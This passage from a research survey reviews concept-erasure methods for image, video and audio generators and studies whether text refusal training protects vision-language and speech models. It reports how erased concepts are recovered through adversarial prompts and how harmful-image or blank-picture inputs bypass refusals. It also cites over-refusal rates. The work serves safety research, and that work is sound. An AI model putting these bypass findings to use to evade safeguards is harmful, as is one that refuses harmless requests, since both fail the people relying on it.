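A second copy, the student, then learns to predict $\epsilon_{\text{tgt}}$ when the prompt names the concept. Suppose the teacher predicts 1 at one position for the empty prompt and 3 for the concept. With $\eta = 1$, the target is −1, which is as far below the empty-prompt prediction as the concept prediction is above it. The ESD-x version trains only the cross-attention layers, and the ESD-u version trains the rest.

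Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, which the same group published in 2024, involves no training. Each cross-attention layer of a U-Net multiplies the text vectors by a key matrix and a value matrix. UCE replaces each such matrix $W_0$ with the $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_0 c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2,$$

where $E$ is the set of concepts to erase, $P$ the set to preserve, and $c_i^*$ a neutral substitute, or anchor, for $c_i$. After the edit, the text vector for "Van Gogh" has roughly the effect that the one for "painting" had before. The solution takes one step of matrix algebra:

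$$W = \Bigl(\sum_{i \in E} W_0 c_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} W_0 c_j c_j^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

This is a least-squares fit, so it can miss all of its targets slightly. Take text vectors with two coordinates and a matrix with the single row (1, 1). The concept to erase is (1, 0) and the concepts to keep are (0, 1) and (1, 1), which give outputs of 1, 1 and 2. The edit should change the first output to 0 and leave the other two alone. The best row is (1/3, 4/3), which gives 1/3, 4/3 and 5/3, so the concept is only partly erased and the outputs for both kept concepts change. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* that, more generally, the more a kept concept overlaps with the erased one, the larger the share of the edit that spills over onto it.

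### What changes in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3

UCE needs separate cross-attention layers, which FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 lack. Both generators also use the text encoder T5 alongside CLIP, which complicates any method that relies on identifying related concepts. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared T5's vector for "nude" with those of more than 30,000 vocabulary entries and found that the nearest were "lean", "deer" and "girl". T5's output is also about 18 times as large as CLIP's, so methods that search through text vectors require a lot of computation.

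The switch from predicting noise to predicting velocity matters much less. On the straight path $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, a little algebra gives $\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)v$. Both of the teacher's predictions start from the same $z_t$, so substituting into ESD's target gives

$$v_{\text{tgt}} = v^*(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl[v^*(z_t, c) - v^*(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr].$$

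This is the old rule with velocity in place of noise, and only the weight on each noise level in the squared error is different.

The algebra partly settles a disagreement in the literature. Fan and colleagues call direct adaptation of the traditional methods infeasible, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, write that most earlier methods do not readily transfer. But Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEM*, write that ESD's construction carries over to the new transformers. ESD's target carries over, and Fan and colleagues themselves train on the velocity version of it, but the list of layers to train does not carry over.

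That choice has a large effect on the scores. On the same 4,703 prompts as in the steering tests, 605 exposed body parts were detected in FLUX.1-dev's images. The count fell to 506 with Fan and colleagues' adaptation of ESD-x and to 312 with their adaptation of ESD-u. Results vary even more on Ring-A-Bell, a benchmark of prompts designed to expose incomplete erasure. The share of prompts that still produced nudity after ESD was 11% with Fan and colleagues' ESD-x, 41% in Lee, Kim and Hwang's *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), and 61% in Sun, Yu and colleagues' *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026). Detector settings and benchmark versions may explain part of the spread. Still, "ESD on FLUX" clearly refers to more than one method, so outperforming a weak adaptation shows little about ESD itself.

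### Training methods for flow matching

EraseAnything (2025) and its successor EraseAnything++ add small trainable matrices to the layers of FLUX that handle text tokens. They train these matrices with ESD's velocity target and a penalty on attention to the word that names the concept. Fan and colleagues had found that setting this attention to zero removed the concept, but small changes in wording brought it back. They therefore shuffle the words of each prompt during training, so that the model can't just learn to ignore one position.

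EraseAnything++ also limits the damage to everything else. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_p$ the gradient of a loss that measures damage to unrelated concepts. The weights move against the direction

$$d = g_e + \lambda g_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{-\,g_p \cdot g_e - \varepsilon}{\lVert g_p \rVert^2}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the damage tolerated per step. If $g_e$ = (1, −1) and $g_p$ = (0, 1), erasing along $g_e$ alone would harm the unrelated concepts. With no tolerance, $\lambda$ is 1 and the step becomes (1, 0), which drops the harmful part. With a tolerance of 0.5 the step is (1, −0.5), so erasure can continue even when the two aims conflict. In practice the method estimates $\lambda$ from changes in the damage loss, which avoids computing two gradients.

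EraseAnything reduced detections from 605 to 199 and EraseAnything++ reduced them to 182, while image quality hardly changed (FID went from 21.3 to 21.7). EraseAnything did less well on the distilled model FLUX.1-schnell. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 602 detections on that model before erasure, 360 after EraseAnything and 419 after ESD.

Leghettas and Püschel describe this family of methods with one formula. If $u_c$ is the teacher's velocity for the concept and $u_a$ its velocity for an anchor prompt, the target is $u_a + s(u_a - u_c)$. ESD uses the empty prompt as its anchor. Setting $s = 0$ gives concept ablation, a 2023 method that trains the model to treat the concept as the anchor. All of these methods measure the distance to the target by squared error, which weights errors along the line between concept and anchor the same as errors in any other direction.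 BEM learns a penalty that can weight the two differently. It alternates between erasing with the current penalty and scoring the resulting model on both erasure and retention.

Leghettas and Püschel isolated the effect of the penalty by replacing only the loss in GEM, another method for flow-matching models. On prompts for bloody scenes, FLUX.1-dev produced disturbing pictures 84% of the time before erasure, 54% after GEM and 14% after BEM. On one set of pornographic prompts, BEM did slightly worse than GEM, at 26% against 22%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a classifier recognised the cartoon character Stitch in 3% of pictures after BEM and 17% after GEM. But after BEM erased Albert Einstein, the classifier recognised Nelson Mandela in only 21% of the pictures that should have shown him, compared with 81% after GEM. BEM also took three and a half hours to erase nudity, compared with four minutes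 for GEM.

Operators will usually want to remove many concepts at once, which is harder than removing one. When Sun, Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to erase twelve concepts together from FLUX.1-schnell, 168 detections of nudity remained and FID rose from 22.0 to 64.7. FlowErase-OPD instead erases each concept in a separate copy of the model, then trains a single student model to imitate all twelve copies, and to imitate the original model on ordinary prompts. This left 66 detections of nudity and an FID of 21.1.

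### Editing one component

Editing methods are attractive because they take seconds. UCE tends to disturb the concepts it should preserve, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues fix this with two projections. The first replaces the hand-picked anchor with the part of the erased concept's vector that lies in the span of several safe concepts, which generally makes the edit smaller. The second allows only edits with $(W - W_0)c_j = 0$ for every preserved concept, so the outputs for those concepts stay exactly the same. In the two-coordinate example above, the preserved vectors span the plane, so no edit is possible. Real text vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so there is normally room for an edit, but less as more concepts are preserved. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report that the method matches or beats earlier ones on several versions of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX.

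Orthogonal concept erasure instead restricts the edit to a rotation of the model's cross-attention matrices. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested three changes to these matrices while a model generated a picture of a cat. Halving all the weights made almost no difference. Rotating the columns of a matrix together turned the cat into something else, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture. They concluded that the concept depends on the direction of the columns, while general quality depends on the angles between them. Their method therefore replaces $W$ with $PW$, where $P$ is a rotation (strictly, any matrix with $P^\top P = I$), and finds the best $P$ using a singular value decomposition. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it erased 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds. A classifier still recognised them in 3% of pictures, compared with 59% after UCE.

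Sun, Yu and colleagues had to edit embedding layers instead of cross-attention in FLUX, and their method was much weaker there. On Ring-A-Bell, it cut the share of prompts that produced nudity from 98% to 5% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 93% to 43% in FLUX.1-dev, slightly better than UCE's 56%.

HiRM, the method of Lee, Kim and Hwang, leaves the image network alone and edits only the CLIP text encoder. Earlier work had traced visual attributes to CLIP's first block, and a method called Diff-QuickFix edits one matrix there. Lee, Kim and Hwang first tried pushing that block's output in random directions. This removed nearly all nudity, but the pictures no longer matched their prompts (CLIP similarity fell from 0.310 to 0.187), presumably because the first block handles features that many concepts share. HiRM still changes only the first block's weights but applies its loss to the output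 of the last block, where the words have combined into a meaning:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - k\,\hat r_t \rVert^2.$$

Here $h_t$ is the final vector at token $t$ of a prompt that contains the concept, $\hat r_t$ is a random direction and $k$ sets its length. Another version replaces the random direction with the vector of a broader or safer concept.

FLUX also contains a CLIP encoder, so Lee, Kim and Hwang replaced it with the edited one, without further training. They tested this swap and several other methods on both generators, using the same Ring-A-Bell prompts. The figures are the percentage of prompts that produced nudity.

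| Method | What it changes | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 96 | 88 |
| ESD | image network, by training | 79 | 41 |
| Concept ablation | image network, by training | 53 | 12 |
| UCE | text projections, by formula | 6 | 65 |
| Diff-QuickFix | CLIP's first block, by formula | 6 | 58 |
| HiRM | CLIP's first block, by training | 0 | 38 |

The ranking reverses between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. The three methods that edit a narrow part of the text pathway were nearly perfect on the older generator and mediocre on the newer one, while the two that train the image network improved. The two columns also differ in setup, since ESD and concept ablation trained a set of layers chosen for FLUX while UCE kept its default settings. But the architectural difference is also a simple reason to expect this pattern. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the whole prompt reaches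 the image through CLIP and the cross-attention layers, so an edit at either point blocks the only route. In FLUX, the prompt also reaches the image through T5, which HiRM does not edit.

UCE's other results on FLUX fit this only loosely. Fan and colleagues' adaptation of UCE left just 173 detections, fewer than EraseAnything++, but FID rose to 30.7, so the edit may have reduced detections partly by degrading the images. HiRM's swap requires a CLIP encoder, so it can't be used on generators such as FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image, which take their text vectors from a language or vision-language model.

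### Correcting the velocity during generation

Differential Vector Erasure changes no weights. At each step it computes the velocity for the concept and for an anchor, and takes the difference $\Delta v = v_{\text{anc}} - v_{\text{era}}$, with velocities pointing from noise towards the image. It then measures how far the user's own velocity points along that difference, $s = v_{\text{user}} \cdot \Delta v / \lVert \Delta v \rVert$, and corrects it only when $s$ falls below a threshold $\tau$:

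$$v_{\text{corr}} = v_{\text{user}} + \gamma(\tau - s)\frac{\Delta v}{\lVert \Delta v \rVert}.$$

If the difference points along (1, 0), with $\tau = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, then a velocity of (−4, 3) points partly towards the concept, so it becomes (0, 3). A velocity of (2, 3) already points away from the concept, so it is unchanged.

The method reduced detections on FLUX.1-dev from 605 to 146, close to the 152 left by activation steering, and FID rose only from 21.3 to 21.7. Without the threshold, a similar setting left 22 detections, but FID rose to 41.5. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues took most of their comparison figures from the EraseAnything paper, including the weaker of the two ESD results, so their table is not independent evidence about the older methods. The correction triples the time per picture, from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. Averaging the differences in advance removes nearly all of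 that delay but leaves 226 detections. Because the correction is not part of the model's weights, anyone who runs an open model can leave it out.

### Autoregressive image generators

ESD does fail when applied directly to autoregressive generators, which build a picture token by token. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this on Janus-Pro in *EAR*, training on randomly chosen patches. The pictures degraded, and erasing "nudity" had no effect on prompts that said "naked". The researchers point out that each patch depends on the ones before it, most patches have nothing to do with the concept, and a language model's representations separate synonyms more finely than CLIP's. EAR therefore sums the loss over windows of neighbouring patches, skips windows where the loss is small, and trains on many prompt pairs written by several language models. It removed "church", "Van Gogh" and "nudity"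 at an average rate of 79%.

Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, found a more basic fault in the direct translation. In a diffusion model, both of the teacher's predictions start from the same noisy image, so their difference isolates the effect of the prompt. In an autoregressive model, earlier work let the teacher generate one token sequence for the concept and another for the empty prompt. After a few tokens these are two different pictures, and subtracting one prediction from the other mostly compares the pictures. Obliviate generates one sequence $\hat x$ from the harmful prompt and uses it for both predictions. With $\ell$ standing for the teacher's scores over possible next tokens, the target at position $k$ is

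$$\ell_{\text{tgt}} = \ell(\hat x_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl[\ell(\hat x_{<k}, c) - \ell(\hat x_{<k}, \varnothing)\bigr].$$

Shakibania and colleagues again use ESD's formula, but make two further changes. First, they train on every position of the sequence at once. Erasure of the Coca-Cola brand from the model Liquid then appeared within 20 training steps, while updating single positions had achieved nothing after 40. Second, they match the whole distribution over next tokens instead of one chosen token, because many image tokens are nearly interchangeable. On Ring-A-Bell, the rate of explicit images from Liquid fell from 91.6% to 3.2%. The method also worked on Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro.

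These unified models generate both images and text. Whether erasing a concept from their images also affects their text is a separate question that belongs under unlearning across modalities.

### Video and sound

In video, an erased concept that is absent from the opening frames can still appear later, because attention across time links the frames. When Fan, Jiang and colleagues trained EraseAnything++ on Open-Sora 2.0 to remove nudity from only the first frame, it appeared later in 24% of the videos that had started without it. Extending the training losses to the whole clip reduced this to 7%.

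EraseAnything++'s developers also compared their own method with VideoEraser and with T2VUnlearning, which trains a video model's velocity prediction away from the concept much as ESD does. On detailed prompts, the share of frames with nudity fell from 59% to 17% with EraseAnything++, 20% with T2VUnlearning and 21% with VideoEraser. On a second set of prompts, T2VUnlearning did slightly better than EraseAnything++, at 7% against 8%. The methods differed more in their side effects. The share of videos with real movement was 58% before erasure and 56% after EraseAnything++, but 45% after T2VUnlearning and 19% after VideoEraser. VideoEraser still got the best score for smooth motion, because a nearly still video has little motion to judge. When T2VUnlearning erased one of ten kinds of object, recognition of the other nine fell from 78% to 54%. With EraseAnything++ it fell only to 76%.

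Facchiano and colleagues (ICLR 2026) instead take the procedure used to find and remove the refusal direction in chat models and apply it to a video model. They use a few pairs of prompts written to differ only in the unsafe concept, average the difference in activations at each layer, and use a low-rank factorisation to separate the concept from any other differences between the prompts. They then edit the video model's weights to remove the concept's direction.

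Little work has been done on audio, and most of it concerns identity and copyright. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), Kim and colleagues trained a text-to-speech model to stop imitating chosen speakers. Given a recording of one of these speakers, the model learns to match what a frozen copy of itself produces from the text alone. Text without a recording serves the same purpose here as the empty prompt in ESD. *No Encore* (2025) reports preliminary attempts to make a text-to-music model forget some of its training data. Neither paper tests whether erasure can stop a generator from producing harmful speech, and the image results give little basis for predicting whether it can.

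### Is the concept gone?

Research on language models also uses a stricter definition of erasure. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the smallest change to a model's activations that prevents any linear classifier from detecting a concept in them. This guarantee covers information inside the model, but only information that a linear classifier can detect. ELM, by Gandikota and colleagues, is closer to the image methods because, like ESD, it targets what the model produces. It compares the probabilities a language model gives to text under two prompts, one presenting the writer as an expert on a dangerous topic and the other as a novice, and trains the model away from the expert probabilities. This applies ESD's contrast to text.

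None of the erasure methods described here has been tested on both a language model and an image generator. The closest is Activation Transport, which reduced toxic text and suppressed objects in images, but it is a steering method. Ideas have moved between the two kinds of model more readily than methods have. For example, HiRM's random directions come from a method for unlearning hazardous knowledge in language models.

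Several of the image methods are designed to block a way of producing a concept. HiRM's encoder swap leaves every weight in FLUX's image network unchanged, so that network can still generate anything it could before. UCE and its successors change how a generator processes certain text vectors, and Differential Vector Erasure changes only the path of generation.

Lee, Kim and Hwang's results suggest that methods that train the image network often leave the concept in it, although in principle they could remove it. Adding HiRM's edited text encoder to a FLUX model already treated with ESD cut the share of Ring-A-Bell prompts that produced nudity from 41% to 13%. With EraseAnything, the share fell from 29% to 3%. If training had removed the concept from the image network, the edited encoder would have had nothing left to block. The damage to Mandela's likeness shows that BEM's edit affected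 features that different faces share, but a model can lose its usual way of producing a face and still be able to draw it.

Specially constructed prompts or further training can recover erased concepts from both U-Net generators and newer flow-matching ones. Fan, Jiang and colleagues tested seven erased versions of FLUX, and all seven failed at least 85% of the time on one test set built for that model. Leghettas and Püschel advise against using an erased model as the only safeguard.

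## Does refusal training on text protect a model that sees images?

Refusal training on text gives a vision-language model only partial and uneven protection against harmful images. Early open models almost never refused them. Several models from 2025 and 2026 refuse most plainly harmful images, but they often answer when the image and question are harmful only in combination.

### How large is the gap?

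In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between text and image safety in three early models. They collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, bloodshed and similar subjects, and had a model write a caption for each. They then asked the vision-language models to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful answer for 89% of the knife captions and 5% of the knife pictures. LLaVA-1.6 did so for 52% of the gun captions and 2% of the gun pictures.

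The text models inside these systems scored almost the same on captions before developers added vision as they did afterward. The added training therefore had not removed their ability to refuse, which was one explanation researchers had proposed. The scores are less useful for measuring danger, because they count refusals that do little for safety, such as declining to describe a photograph of a cigarette.

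Newer models vary far more. In Li and colleagues' comparison, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the lowest refusal rate for harmful pictures, at 10%, and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest, at 93%. Both are natively multimodal, so building a model to handle pictures from the start does not ensure that it will refuse harmful ones. A variant of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons before answering refused only 51% of harmful pictures, although it refused 98.5% of harmful text requests.

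The choice of test matters nearly as much as the choice of model. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 89% of harmful pictures in that comparison, but *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a 92% attack success rate for the same model on HoliSafe benchmark items that pair a harmless question with an unsafe picture. The rate was 27 to 33% on items with unsafe text. Li and colleagues' fixed request for steps probably made the harm easier to recognise than a harmless question would have.

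### A mismatch at the layers that trigger refusal

Xu and colleagues looked for the layer where refusal begins. They converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities and found the first layer at which the probability of a word such as "sorry" rose more than that of any other word. Attention to the harmful words peaked around the same layers, and hiding those words at these layers reduced refusals more than hiding them at other layers. The activations for a picture barely resembled those for its caption at these layers.

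They then added the caption's average activation to every image token. The models refused more of the harmful pictures, especially when they added it at the layers already identified. This shows that those layers can trigger a refusal while the model is processing a picture. The result is weaker evidence that misalignment causes the failure, because the added activation also carries the caption's content, and the model may be refusing the caption.

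The remedy, text-guided alignment, acts while a developer is teaching the text model to see. Let $I$, $C$ and $R$ be the average activations at one layer for a picture, its caption and a related text retrieved from a database. The method adds this loss at every layer:

$$-\cos(I,C)+\log\bigl(1+e^{\cos(R,C)-\cos(I,C)}\bigr).$$

The first term pulls the picture towards its caption. The second penalises the model when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the picture is. If $\cos(R,C)$ is 0.6, raising $\cos(I,C)$ from 0.3 to 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.55 to −0.20.

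Without safety training on pictures, the resulting model avoided harmful answers for 31% of gun pictures and 29% of knife pictures. LLaVA-1.6, built on the same text model, did so for 2% and 1%, and the text model did so for 52% and 46% when given captions. The method recovered somewhat more than half of the text protection in these two categories. The model kept its accuracy on general vision tests, but those tests do not measure how often it refuses harmless pictures.

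### A shift that even a blank picture causes

Adding a picture can also weaken refusal when all the harm is in the text. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, paired harmful questions with harmless pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 2% of the questions without pictures and 62% with them. With a blank picture the figure was still 57%, so the content of the pictures can't have been the main cause.

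Liu and colleagues blame the modality gap: any picture moves the activations out of the region that refusal training covered. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, inputs with a picture and inputs without one formed separate groups. Their method, cross-modality representation manipulation (CMRM), estimates the displacement and reverses it during generation:

$$h^* = h_{\text{picture}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}}).$$

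Suppose a harmful question produces the activation (3, 1) on its own, (1, 2) with a blank picture and (1, 4) with a real one, and the first coordinate controls refusal. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected activation for the question with the real picture is (3, 3). The first coordinate returns to its text-only value, and the second still includes the difference between the real picture and the blank one.

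Correcting each input separately reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 62% to 3%. Its score for open-ended answers fell from 79.2 to 77.3 and its accuracy on science questions from 68.0% to 66.1%. Values of $\alpha$ well above 1 made models too cautious to be useful. If the question is harmless without the picture, its text activation contains no refusal to restore, so the correction helps only if the picture's own content already points towards refusal.

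Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, found that the displacement is towards the activations of safe requests. They trained a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe requests using the model's activations for text. It was about 90% accurate on text but labelled about 70% of unsafe requests with pictures as safe. Activations had moved further towards the safe side for requests the model failed to refuse than for those it refused.

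Their correction, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the displacement that lies along the safety direction $s$:

$$\hat x = x_{\text{picture}} - \frac{(x_{\text{picture}} - x_{\text{caption}})\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s.$$

Algebra shows that $\hat x\cdot s = x_{\text{caption}}\cdot s$, so the method takes its safety reading from a caption that the model writes and will miss any danger that the caption omits. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success fell from 69% to 40% for pictures of harmful writing, and from 45% to 38% for generated pictures. The share of harmless inputs misjudged as unsafe rose by at most 1.6 percentage points across four models.

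ShiftDC helped a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, much less. *Transfer Safety Awareness* reports that the model's rate of unsafe answers fell only from 47% to 43% on SIUO, a benchmark in which the picture and the question are each harmless but their combination is not. On similar items from HoliSafe, attack success rose from 57% to 86% with ShiftDC.

The blank-picture effect has mostly disappeared from newer models. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding a blank picture to a harmful request lowered the refusal rate by at most seven points in any of the ten models, and raised it by ten points in Qwen3-VL-2B.

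Even in the early models, adding pictures must have made safe and unsafe requests harder to tell apart, as well as displacing them. When Zou and colleagues retrained their classifier on requests with pictures, it reached only about 65% accuracy. A displacement that moved every input equally would have left the retrained classifier as accurate as before.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes many directions instead of one. Its method, CARE, looks for directions $u$ along which activations vary much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones, by maximising

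$$\frac{u^\top C_m u}{u^\top C_b u},$$

where $C_m$ and $C_b$ are the covariance matrices of the harmful and harmless activations. It projects out the top 256 directions, once for the image side and once for the text side, and blends the two results, giving more weight to whichever projection changed the activation more.

CARE cut attack success on Qwen2.5-VL from 69% to 3% in one test. That test used pictures optimised to defeat the model, so the result is weak evidence of how well CARE works on ordinary harmful photographs. CARE also increased over-refusal. Refusals rose from 15% to 22% on harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, and by no more than 2.5 points on three ordinary benchmarks.

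### Overlooking the danger, or seeing it and carrying on

Another explanation is that the model attends too little to the dangerous part of the picture. In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B how to make "the item in the image" and showed it pictures of harmless objects, such as chairs, or dangerous ones, such as explosives. The model gave little attention to the object in either case, and its activations barely separated the two groups.

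Adding a safety instruction to the prompt pushed both groups towards refusal without separating them, which explains why such instructions cause over-refusal. Adding a short description of the picture increased both attention to the object and the separation between the groups. The description worked better with the picture than in place of it.

Park and colleagues use this to decide how strongly to intervene. Their method first runs the request with a description and a safety instruction added, and measures how closely the start of the answer resembles a typical refusal. It converts that into a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1. It then returns to the original request and moves the activation $h$ towards $\mu$, an average activation from refusals of harmful text:

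$$h' = h + r(\mu - h).$$

A harmless request gets a score near 0, so the method barely changes it. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method cut the attack success rate from 47% to 8% on one benchmark and from 40% to 3% on another, without lowering the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about pictures. Leaving the description and safety instruction in the prompt was about as safe but lowered the MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 28.6. The full method did lower Qwen-VL-Chat's MM-Vet score, from 48.7 to 46.9.

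*Transfer Safety Awareness* looked for the same attention problem in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3. Harmful words received 16% of the attention to text, while harmful image tokens received 3% of the attention to the picture. These shares are hard to compare because a picture usually has many more tokens than a question, and the dangerous object may cover only a few of them. The low attention may also result partly from the missing refusal. When the researchers added a safety direction to the activations, attention to the harmful image tokens rose.

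The paper's analysis of 200 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B is more informative. In 37% of them, the answer did not address the dangerous element, while in the other 63% the model responded to it without treating it as a danger. In one case, it identified a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its parts. Poor attention could explain the first group but is a much less natural explanation for the second.

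The proposed remedy, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), computes a direction from the difference between the model's activations on harmful text it refuses and its activations on risky image-text pairs it answers. It then trains this direction to have little effect on harmless inputs. With SRT, unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B on SIUO fell from 47% to 20%, and the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the gain did not come only from refusing more. Attack success was still 64% on HoliSafe's pairs of harmless text and unsafe pictures.

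Two of the other results are less convincing because they come from benchmarks that the researchers also used to fit the direction. Unsafe answers on VLSBench fell from 34% to 1.5%, and the score on MM-Vet held steady, but the fitting data included 300 items from VLSBench and all of MM-Vet. The score on MME, a general vision test that the researchers did not use for fitting, was almost unchanged.

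### A refusal signal that comes late

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, traced the refusal signal through the layers. They converted each layer's activation into scores over the vocabulary and measured how closely these matched a list of refusal words. Plainly harmful questions produced a strong signal, with or without a matching picture. Indirect requests produced a weaker signal that peaked in later layers, and latest when the request relied on a generated picture. Attacks succeeded more often when the signal peaked later.

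The mere presence of a picture did not delay the signal in this experiment. Indirect requests delayed it even in text, so part of the apparent vision failure may be a general difficulty with implied harm.

Jiang and colleagues turned the signal into a detector. It adds up the match with refusal words over the most informative layers and flags inputs whose total exceeds a threshold, without changing the model. On LLaVA, its average AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random harmful input above a random harmless one) was 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the best competing method. On Qwen-VL, it was 0.83. The number of false alarms depends on the threshold the operator sets. The detector works because some refusal signal remains in requests that the model goes on to answer.

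### Safety training with pictures

Developers can also train the model directly to refuse harmful pictures. VLGuard, a 2024 dataset by Zong and colleagues, contains safety examples that combine pictures and text. Liu and colleagues compared it with their own method, CMRM, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Mixing VLGuard into the model's original training data reduced unsafe answers from 62% to 2%, and fine-tuning on it afterwards reduced them to 0.2%. The score for open-ended answers rose from 79.2 to about 88. CMRM reduced unsafe answers to 3% with a slight loss in general quality, so training with pictures was safer and better for general quality on this model. However, someone has to collect the examples, and the training may not cover harms they leave out.

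Safety training with pictures also seems to work for models that control robots. *HazardArena* (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Adding refusal examples to their fine-tuning cut their completion rate on hazardous tasks from 22% to 1% in one model and from 33% to 4% in the other. Their success on safe tasks did not fall. The paper also tested using a separate vision-language model to judge each action. The best judge detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards.

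Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeRI* that safety training changes every answer, including those that were already safe, and can weaken general ability. They instead train a small add-on that switches on only when an answer begins to turn unsafe. The add-on learns from examples in which an unsafe opening is followed by a transition and then a safe continuation.

Some current models already over-refuse. In Li and colleagues' tests, the four models that refused more than 88% of harmful pictures also refused 17 to 25% of harmless questions paired with an unrelated harmful picture. They refused only about 1 to 2% of the same questions without a picture. Over-refusal makes a model less useful to someone with an ordinary question about a news photograph.

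### One failure or several?

Three of the explanations probably describe the same failure at different points. If a picture's content reaches the middle layers in a form unlike text, the parts of the model that trigger refusal receive a weak input. This would cause both low attention to the dangerous object and a late refusal signal. The interventions fit this account because a short description of the picture improved both attention and the separation of safe from dangerous requests.

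Li and colleagues' study of individual neurons supports it too. They identified neurons that contribute to refusal by replacing each neuron's activation with its average on safe requests and checking whether refusal became less likely. They found 48 to 130 such neurons per model using harmful text, but at most nine using harmful pictures. Silencing the neurons found with text lowered refusal of harmful pictures by 20 points on average, even though the accompanying text request was neutral. Silencing the few found with pictures had no consistent effect. When these models refuse a picture, they apparently rely considerably on the neurons they use to refuse text.

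The general displacement is better treated as a separate failure. It occurs with blank pictures and with harm stated in words. It has largely disappeared in newer models, yet they still answer many requests whose harm is visual. This would also explain why correcting the displacement helped LLaVA-1.5 a great deal but ShiftDC barely helped Qwen3-VL.

Some of the remaining gap may have little to do with vision. One SIUO item asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, and the picture suggests that the friend may not be able to. A text model could easily miss the same point in a written description. *Transfer Safety Awareness* compared openly harmful wording with innocent wording beside the same picture, so both how openly the harm was stated and where it appeared changed. Replacing the picture with an accurate caption and keeping the question the same would separate the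 two. If the model still answered, refusal training on text with more examples of implied harm might help with pictures too.

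## Does refusal training on text protect a model that hears speech?

Refusal training on text protects several recent speech models almost as well when a harmful request is spoken as when it is written. Some older models lost most of that protection for spoken requests, and some current ones still lose part of it. The protection is much weaker when the words are harmless and the danger comes from who is speaking or who else is listening.

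Speech is easier to compare with text than pictures are, because a recording can contain exactly the same words.

### Refusal of the same words, written and spoken

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gave voice assistants 520 harmful instructions, first in writing and then as synthetic speech. Several models refused almost all the written instructions but complied with most of the spoken ones. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and requests from 20 categories of harm, and found that refusal rates barely fell when the requests were spoken. The table gives the percentage of harmful English requests that each model refused.

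| Study | Model | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-Omni | 98.5 | 11.4 |
| | VITA | 95.2 | 26.7 |
| | Mini-Omni | 86.4 | 37.1 |
| | Qwen2-Audio | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| | DiVA | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 |
| | MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| | Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| | Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 |

GPT-4o-Audio refused 97% of the spoken requests in the newer study, but it accepted no text-only input, so this rate cannot be compared with a refusal rate on text.

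LLaMA-Omni's failure came from the way it takes in audio, or from the training that taught it to do so, rather than from its language backbone. When Chen and colleagues used a speech recogniser to give the same Llama model transcripts of the spoken requests, it refused 98% of them.

Gemini-3-Pro's higher refusal rate in speech is harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues attacked the models, refusal rates fell sharply in both text and speech, but often further in text. They suggest that models give longer, more detailed answers to text and fall back on short refusals in speech. The same may be true of plain requests. But every request in this part of the test was harmful, so the higher rate could partly reflect a general reluctance to answer spoken questions.

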